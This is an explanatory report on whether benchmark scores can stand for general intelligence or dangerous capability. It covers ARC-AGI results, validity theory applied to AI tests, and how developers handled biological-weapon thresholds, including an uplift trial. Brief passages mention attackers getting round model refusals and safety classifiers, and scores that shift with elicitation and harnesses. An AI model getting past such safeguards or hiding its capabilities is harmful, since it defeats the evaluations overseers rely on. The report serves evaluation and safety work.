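In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on private tasks, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent that year. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet had co-founded to run the tests, called the result a genuine breakthrough but not AGI, and gave checkable reasons. The model still failed some very easy tasks, and early data suggested it might score under 30 percent on the next version of the test, where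 a smart person would get over 95. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training tasks. Chollet's rules allowed that, but ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training and could not say how much it had helped.

The larger run cost about $4,560 per task, compared with roughly $5 for a person. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Cost is only a rough measure of how much experience and built-in knowledge a system needs, which is what Chollet had defined, but a score alone shows neither the cost nor those needs.

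ARC Prize released two successors. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker plays unfamiliar games without instructions or a stated goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. An AI that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 gets 1 percent for that level. The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. All three are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, though other models tie it on the first test.

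| Test | Released | Early score | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best leading model at release) | 100% |

### What ARC Prize had announced beforehand

Chollet had planned for new versions from the start. In 2019 he listed the fixed question-and-answer format as a weakness and suggested letting test-takers interact with a task and scoring them on how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3 does something close to this. Work on ARC-AGI-2 had begun by 2022, two years before o3. ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence "definitionally a moving target."

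The explanation that models had found a shortcut was also on record by 2019, and evidence for it came later. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, used the correct ARC code for turning numbers into colors, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised its score. Later results also support the shortcut explanation. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5 percent on the first test, and they score 82 and 84 percent on the second. On the third, Inkling scores under 3 percent and Sonnet 72. The software around the models may explain some of that gap, but two systems can evidently score about the same on the puzzles and very differently in an unfamiliar game.

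Chollet's later description of ARC-AGI-1 is harder to defend. In 2025 he said he had designed it as "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible," in a remark quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. In 2019 he had said that a program that could solve the test at human level would have nearly the scope of human cognition. His earlier doubts make the contrast less sharp, but he still downgraded the milestone after the result. He did not discard it altogether. ARC Prize (2025) maintained that the test had "pinpointed the arrival" of AI systems that reason before answering.

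ARC Prize presented the third test as something close to a warning sign. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* said that "we do not yet have AGI" and cited its dataset as proof.

Scores rose within five months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It called the result a step change and meaningful progress, which matched what Chollet had said about a rapid rise. It declined to call Astra AGI, and said it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

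Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between turns. *ARC-AGI-3* had said that official scores would not use a harness, partly because researchers could build one that raised a model from 0 to 97 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. The lower figure counts under that rule, and it falls short of the human level the paper had set for beating the test. The reason for the rule applies less clearly to the second harness, because it relies on general features that any developer can use. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9 percent with an older model's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.

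*Summits and Goalposts* defends the series as the Neptune kind of revision, since each version specifies in advance what is still missing. That seems mostly right. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and that passing any one version would not show that a machine has general ability. In 2024 ARC Prize said AGI would be here when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. No single result can establish that. Researchers can at least measure how long models take to catch up. Models took about five years to reach 85 percent on the first test, no more than fifteen months on the second, and under six months on the third with the more generous harness.

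In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI and pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused him of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped write a separate definition of AGI. Marcus made the bet more than a year and a half before Astra, so he did not invent it in response. But a person with two published standards can choose between them after the result, unless they have already said which one is decisive.

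### Signs of intelligence and signs of hazard

For safety, the question is usually whether a system can do a particular kind of harm, with or without general ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 alongside 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Suppose a critic shows that a model finds security flaws by trying enormous numbers of possibilities, without general ability. The critic then has good reason to say that a model without general ability would have a 60 percent chance of passing. But a model *unable to break into real systems* may still have only a 10 percent chance. If the odds of general ability and of danger both start at 1 to 9, a pass raises the probability of general ability to 14 percent and the probability of danger to 50 percent.

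Other explanations for a result do make it weaker evidence of danger. A model that memorized the answers to a hacking test might fail against new software, and one that succeeded only against undefended targets might fail against a real company.

Judging general ability and judging hazard can call for different scores from the same test. ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness for judging general ability, because outside help makes it unclear whose intelligence solved the problem. But an attacker will use whatever works, so the higher score is the better guide to hazard.

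Marcus rejected the AGI claim, but in the same post he wrote that not knowing how Astra works left him less sure what new risks it might bring, and that he doubted the world was ready. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reasons similarly that a system could upend schools without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI.

### A test for any downgrade

The case for downgrading a milestone is stronger if someone proposed the rival explanation before the result. An explanation proposed afterward may still be true, but it needs more support. The explanation should also have evidence of its own, such as a drop in the score when testers change the questions. It also matters whether the explanation, if true, makes the harm less likely.

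Suppose a model passes a hacking test that its developer had named as a warning sign, and the developer says the model had seen the test's tasks during training. People have had this concern for years, and testers can check it by trying the model on software written after its training ended. If the model did poorly, that would be a real reason for reassurance. The planned response should go ahead, however, if the developer's objection is instead that the model only recombines known techniques. That objection may be just as old and well supported, but known techniques can also be used to break into computers.

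## What must be shown before a test score can stand for a dangerous capability?

A developer who says that a model passed a hacking test only because it had already seen the tasks is disputing what the score means. Psychologists have worked on such disputes for decades, because most of what they want to measure, such as anxiety or intelligence, is a construct, which is a trait that can't be observed directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct.

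### A network of expected relations

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out what it required. An employer who gives job applicants a puzzle with blocks can check later whether the high scorers became better workers, but a psychologist testing how prone people are to anxiety has no perfect measure to check the test against. AI developers face the same difficulty with the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, because nobody can safely let novices try.

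Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students hate to fail. To decide, a researcher works out what else should be true in each case. If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should strike their fraternity brothers as tense and should think less clearly after a painful electric shock. In the example, both are true, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.55. Scores have almost no relation to social class or career goals, which counts against ambition as the explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a nomological network.

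A network for the pathogen ability might include the predictions that virologists would find a capable model's advice usable and that novices who consulted the model would get further with harmless laboratory tasks. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory about the construct is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Researchers may choose the explanation they find most promising. But if they reinterpret the test or change the theory, Cronbach and Meehl require them to gather new data, normally before publishing the new version, because rationalizing a failed prediction doesn't validate the construct.

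Their account does allow a measure to gain trust over time. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists found simple laws relating thermometer readings to other quantities, such as the pressure of a gas. Now a person who feels cold in a room at 25 degrees doesn't conclude that the thermometer is broken. Similarly, a good test of a dangerous capability could eventually deserve more trust than the expert opinions its designers first checked it against.

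Cronbach and Meehl also borrowed the rule that if coaching raises a pupil's test score and improves the pupil's schoolwork, the test is still measuring something real. If only the score goes up, the test is a poor measure. So the common complaint that a developer trained its model on, say, virology questions isn't enough to discredit a test, because the training may also have made the model more useful to someone in a laboratory.

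### What else a score can pick up

Two tests can agree just because they have the same format. To detect this, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 measuring several traits by several methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree, which they called convergent evidence. For discriminant evidence, those measures should also agree more closely than measures of different traits that share a method.

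Suppose testers measure many models' virology and hacking skills, each with a multiple-choice quiz and a practical task. If virology quiz scores correlate more strongly with hacking quiz scores than with practical virology scores, the quizzes mostly measure general ability or skill at quizzes. This could easily happen, because models that improve at one thing often improve at others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group, recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities when developers want a quick comparison between models. Such benchmarks can show that a new model is weaker all around than one already considered safe, but they are much less useful for showing that a high score reflects skill in virology specifically.

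*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main ways a test can go wrong. It can cover too little of what it is meant to measure, as when a virology quiz has no questions about rescuing a failed experiment. Its scores can also depend on something irrelevant. A science exam full of long, complicated sentences gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a reading test gives pupils who already know the passage scores that are too high.

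A model that has memorized the test questions scores too high, while one that refuses to discuss viruses because of its safety training scores too low. The low score is the more dangerous error, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to distinguish between a model that refuses to answer and one that can't.

### Borsboom's dissent

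Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this tradition had the wrong emphasis. In their view, a test of an attribute is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes mercury expand, and no set of correlations could replace that fact. On this view, researchers should study the process that produces the scores rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

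This is awkward for a threshold about helping novices, because it is doubtful that such helpfulness is an attribute of a model. It also depends on the novice, the equipment and what the novice could have found online anyway. A virology quiz might be a valid measure of what a model knows about viruses, but on Borsboom's definition it could not measure a danger that lies partly outside the model. People would need other evidence to show whether the knowledge leads to harm. Keeping claims about the model separate from claims about the world seems useful for anyone writing a threshold.

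The definition is also very hard to meet for large language models, because researchers often have to infer the process from how scores change when they alter the test.

### Validity in AI research

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating tests, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach did much to bring these ideas into machine learning with a 2021 paper on fairness. They pointed out that software rating a defendant's risk of reoffending, or a teacher's effectiveness, uses what people can record to stand in for something they can't observe. Some of the harm such software does comes from the mismatch between the two.

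In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used and how it was scored. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from chance. These were mostly ordinary research benchmarks. Developers may take more care over tests for dangerous capabilities, but some of those tests are multiple-choice benchmarks with the same weaknesses.

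*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a flawed benchmark can still support a modest claim. Its example is GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer other questions of that kind, provided the questions cover the subjects well and the result holds up under other conditions. The score is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialized scientific questions in general, and much weaker evidence of a general ability to reason. To support that last claim, researchers would need something like Cronbach and Meehl's network, which the paper says AI evaluation still lacks.

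They also draw on the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who hold that a test can be valid for a practical purpose if it predicts the right outcome, even when nobody agrees on what it measures. This view suits warning signs, which only have to predict danger. But a correlation found in last year's models may fail in models trained by a new method, and people may not learn this until the sign has missed a danger. Knowing why a score predicts danger, as Borsboom and colleagues demand, makes it easier to foresee when it will stop doing so.

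Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. The developers of those models have many more obligations. If the benchmarks don't track the risk, the classification could give people a false sense of security.

### From a quiz score to a pathogen

The psychometrician Michael Kane thought validity theory gave people too little help in choosing what to check. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he wrote that test developers who hear only that more evidence is better will tend to collect whatever is easiest. He told them to write out the whole argument from the score to the conclusion, find its most doubtful assumptions and test those first, because the argument is no stronger than its weakest assumption. It can even be weaker, since if an argument has four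 steps and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all four are sound is about 41 percent.

Kane's approach now usually has four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains them for people who train doctors. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option virology questions correctly, and someone concludes that the model would help a novice make a pathogen and that the developer must therefore add safeguards.

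The first assumption is that the 70 correct answers reflect knowledge. Some may be lucky guesses. If the model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 70 percent suggests that it can answer about 60 percent without guessing. The wording of the options may also reveal some answers. Testers can check this by showing the model the options without the questions. If it still does well, the score reflects something other than virology.

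The score may also be too low because the testers put very little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. If a second team gets 85 from the same model with better instructions, the first team's 70 was an underestimate.

**Generalization.** The next assumption is that the model would do about as well on other virology questions. With only 100 questions, chance alone gives a margin of error of about nine points either way. A larger problem is that the model may have seen these questions in training. Testers can check by writing new ones, and if the score drops to 45, the original 70 was poor evidence of how well the model handles virology in general.

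A total score can also hide a gap, because strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Messick made this criticism of Kane's example of an algebra test used to place students in a mathematics course. To make a pathogen, a person has to get every essential step right. A model could do very well on questions about viral genetics and very badly on questions about keeping cell cultures alive, and still score 70. Testers could catch such gaps by setting a separate cut score, the value at which a threshold counts as reached, for each essential step.

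**Extrapolation** is the inference from how well a model answers questions to how well it can help someone do laboratory work. A student's high mark in a virology exam is some evidence of laboratory skill, because students tend to learn the facts and the skills during the same training. A language model may have learned the facts entirely from text. Cook and Hatala warn that evidence of validity strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and group for which researchers collected it. Evidence that an exam works for students therefore doesn't carry over to models.

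How much the model helps also depends on the novice, who may not know what to ask, may describe a failed experiment badly, or may understand the advice but be unable to carry it out. The most direct evidence against this step would come from a trial in which novices with the model did no better at comparable harmless work than novices with only the internet. Researchers have since run a laboratory trial of this kind. Such a trial could also show that the quiz understated the danger, if novices did well with a model that had scored only 50, since a model that can't recall a fact in a quiz may still be good at talking a person through a problem.

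**Decision.** Even if the model would help a novice, it doesn't follow that the developer should add a particular safeguard. Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* separates support for what a score means from support for how people use it. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and often finds cancers that didn't need treatment. An AI safeguard could be similarly unhelpful if users could easily get around it, or if anyone could download an equally capable model.

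The decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the expected harm if it does and the developer releases it without safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the harm. The safeguards are worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the harm would be 20 times as large as the cost, a probability above 5 percent is enough, so a developer can have good reason to add safeguards even if it thinks the model probably lacks the ability.

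### Ruling out and ruling in

Kane's example of an algebra placement test shows why a low score and a high score need different evidence. A college uses the test to decide which students are ready for calculus. Students who can't do algebra will probably struggle, so a low score is a good reason to keep them out of the course. To conclude that a high scorer is ready, the college must also assume that students above the cut score know enough to succeed. To check this, it would need to look at how such students did in calculus.

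The easy chemistry and biology questions in Karnofsky's primer work the same way. They are rule-out tests, in which only the model's failure is conclusive. In one version, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that a would-be attacker lacks, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model can supply it. If it can't, the bottleneck remains and the risk is low. If it can, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or move to a harder test. The hardest kind is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a large part of a realistic but safe version of the task, some with the model and some without.

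Ruling out a capability still takes evidence, because experts can be wrong about bottlenecks as well as precursors. Kane noted that an algebra test might predict success in calculus poorly if the calculus instructor also taught the algebra that students needed. A novice might likewise learn the missing technique from a video or a friend and need the model only for the rest. One of the main advantages of a threat simulation is that it doesn't depend on guessing the right bottleneck. Testers must also elicit the model's best performance, because a failure caused by poor elicitation doesn't show that the model lacks the capability.

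A rule-out test becomes less useful as models approach saturation, the point at which they score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass a certain quiz 99 percent of the time. When the quiz is new, only 30 percent of models without the ability can pass. A few years later, nearly all models have learned the textbook facts, and 98 percent of those without the ability can pass.

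| | New quiz | Saturated quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model without the ability passes | 30% | 98% |
| Probability of the ability after a pass | 27% | 10% |
| Probability of the ability after a failure | 0.2% | 5% |

A pass on the saturated quiz leaves the probability that the model is dangerous unchanged at 10 percent, so it is not evidence of either danger or safety. A failure would lower the probability only to 5 percent, and almost no model fails. Developers therefore need a different source of evidence. When tests of AI research ability saturated, Anthropic turned to a survey of its own staff.

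A pass on a saturated test does not justify carrying on as before. If the harm would be 20 times the cost of safeguards, the remaining 10 percent chance is enough to justify them. The starting probability may also need to be higher for a newer model, since models that know more virology have often improved in other relevant ways.

### Naming the broken step

Kane's steps make it easier to judge an objection to a passed test, because we can ask the objector which step fails. Someone might say that the questions leaked, which concerns generalization, or that a quiz isn't laboratory work, which concerns extrapolation. Someone who says only that the model doesn't really understand biology hasn't identified a step.

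It also helps to ask whether the objection would have applied if the model had failed, because a developer that raises it only when the result is inconvenient is making an excuse. Suppose a developer released three models without special safeguards because they had done badly on a virology quiz. A fourth model does well, and the developer says that quizzes have nothing to do with making pathogens. If that is true, the earlier low scores were no evidence of safety, and the developer should have tested those three models in some other way.

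Some fair objections apply only to a pass. Leaked questions can raise a score but will rarely lower it, so a model that fails despite the leak probably lacks the knowledge. The developer could also say that virology knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability, which is consistent with trusting the earlier low scores. But this was already true when the developer chose the quiz, so it should have either arranged a harder test to follow a pass or agreed to add safeguards after a pass alone. If it did neither, the quiz was never a warning sign, because no score on it could have led to action.

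## What happened when models reached the biology thresholds?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that a new model was close to being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI then applied the safeguards they had promised for models with that ability, although neither could show that its model had it.

### Three definitions of one hazard

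By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and nine of these included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Most companies define their thresholds qualitatively. Microsoft prefers this approach because it is flexible and the science is still young. xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores.

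The table compares three companies' definitions of their lower biology threshold, which covers help for people without great expertise or resources. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
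| What the model does | Significantly helps them create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | Gives them meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Gives them uplift that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Baseline for comparison | Tools available in 2023 (from its test report) | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Measure | None in the definition | Types of test, with examples | Unspecified "reference scenarios" |
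| Cut score | None in the definition | "Indicative thresholds," without figures | None in the definition |
| Response | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security | Security and deployment safeguards |

None of the definitions specifies how much help is too much, so they are vague in the same way as the first frameworks. Google's threshold also depends on expected harm, which can't be measured by testing the model alone. Testers would also have to estimate how many people might try to make a weapon. That number can change, so the same model could be above the threshold one year and below it the next.

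The fixed baselines are a strength because small improvements add up when each new model is compared with the tools of 2021 or 2023. A developer that instead compared each model with the chatbots already on sale might find only a small improvement every time and never reach the threshold. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

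The same document defines indicative thresholds as scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers them alongside all other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. In May 2026 it also revised its higher threshold, on novel chemical and biological weapons, to track the danger better, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026.

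### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not used for any earlier model. The system card, the test report released with the model, gives threshold scores and results for Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Cut score | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning to acquire a biological weapon | 2.8× or less: acceptable; 5× or more: significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
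| Long virology task 1 | Under 50%: ruled out; over 80%: ruled in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Multiple-choice virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

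The first row comes from a trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, but every participant made at least one critical error. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

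The results conflicted. An uplift of 2.53× was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but a score of 83 percent on the first virology task was above the threshold for concluding that the danger was present. The system card gives no formula for combining the results. It also presents the thresholds and results together, so a reader cannot tell from the card alone whether the thresholds were set before the results were known.

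Another problem was that no model could have reached an uplift of 5×, because the internet group scored 25 percent and even perfect plans from the other group would have produced only 4×. Anthropic also listed an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that meant a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too. The groups were small, and Anthropic gave both averages a range of 13 points either way. If the true values lay at opposite ends of those ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3× or as high as 6.3×.

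The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored above the experts' average on the multiple-choice virology test, and Anthropic had released it under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic now called the test saturated. This was fair for a rule-out test, but it meant that one of the cut scores in the table could no longer affect the decision.

Opus 4 received stronger safeguards because Anthropic was uncertain about its capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that a model needs these safeguards if it reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that it is sufficiently far below. Anthropic judged Opus 4's uplift close enough to the threshold that it could not rule the capability out. It did rule it out for Sonnet 4.

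Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards since it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it saw that its next model might need them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. The company offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. To make the model's weights harder to steal, Anthropic required two people to approve access and limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. The company said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 didn't need them.

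Anthropic carried out the response it had promised, but it was free to change that promise and had narrowed it slightly just before the release. On May 14 it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal the weights. Until then the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published as news of the activation came out, accused the company of a broader retreat.

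### OpenAI and Google

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

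The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40 percent, including the much older GPT-4o. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave the models ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could considerably speed up people with laboratory experience, but it made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

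Readers could compare the results with these human scores, but the biology section does not state what result would have meant High. An independent summary, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, notes that the agent performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released without the High designation. So the scores don't explain the change in designation very well, and much of it came from OpenAI's judgment about where the trend was heading. The same summary notes that this was the first time OpenAI had based its case for safety on safeguards, and not just on a lack of dangerous abilities. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

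Google reported its finding in August 2025, in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. The model knew enough about some CBRN scenarios to reach an early-warning level, which Google sets below the threshold to flag that a model might cross it before the next round of tests. Karnofsky's primer had recommended this kind of buffer, which let Google report a warning without saying that the model had crossed the threshold.

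OpenAI soon made this precaution routine. It treated its next major reasoning model the same way, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*. By August 2026, the High group included the updated models described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*. These models came out as the company was giving even its free users a more capable default model.

### A trial in a real laboratory

All of these decisions relied on tests of what models know or can write. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg asked whether such tests capture the risk of amateurs developing biological weapons. A large experiment that began the same month addressed part of that question.

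Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under ASL-3. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a working laboratory. They received only safety training, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

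The five tasks used a harmless virus to stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The researchers preregistered the trial, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team relaxed one success criterion after the experiment ended, but before anyone analyzing the data knew who had used AI.

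| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all tasks combined | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but there were only nine successes, so different results for one or two people could have changed the comparison. The interval includes success rates with AI from a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

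Other results suggest AI helped a little. People in the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 percent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5 percent of the others, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The combined estimate of 1.42 implies a probability of about 86 percent that AI helps with a typical task, but the team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

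AI was least useful where the models had to work with DNA sequences. People using AI requested supplies sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

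The trial is evidence about what Kane calls extrapolation. Opus 4 had produced an uplift of 2.53× in Anthropic's planning exercise, while the trial's best estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42×. The first figure is based on grades for written plans and the second on success rates, so they don't measure the same thing, but the gap is in the direction Anthropic expected. Anthropic had said in its system card that written exercises were much weaker stand-ins for real attempts.

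In the trial, more than half of the people without AI used the internet to learn how to grow cells, a skill that experts often assume requires a knack and personal teaching. A developer that had counted on this skill as a bottleneck would have erred in the other direction, by overestimating the protection it gave.

Hong and colleagues tested separate tasks rather than a whole attack, so participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, was one of the trial's two funders with a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. Even a precise result would not have shown whether the models had crossed a threshold because, as the researchers note, people in the field do not agree on how much help to a novice is meaningful.

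### What the trial can say about newer models

The strongest models of late 2026 are more than a year newer than most of those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do, since both the models and people's skill in using them would improve. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training.

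Some of the findings should stay useful for longer. The success rate of people without AI doesn't depend on any model, so later experiments can use it as a realistic baseline. The record of where people got stuck is also useful for testing new models. If a new model reliably gives correct DNA sequences, which testers can check in days, it removes one of the main obstacles people faced in 2025. It is harder to check whether the model can teach someone to handle cells well.

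Developers have also begun to test abilities that reduce the need for hands-on human work. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 includes a simulated test of how much laboratory work the model can do on its own (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). In another test, the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet shared publicly, so it cannot have memorized the answers, though the sample is small. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

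### The lower and higher thresholds in 2026

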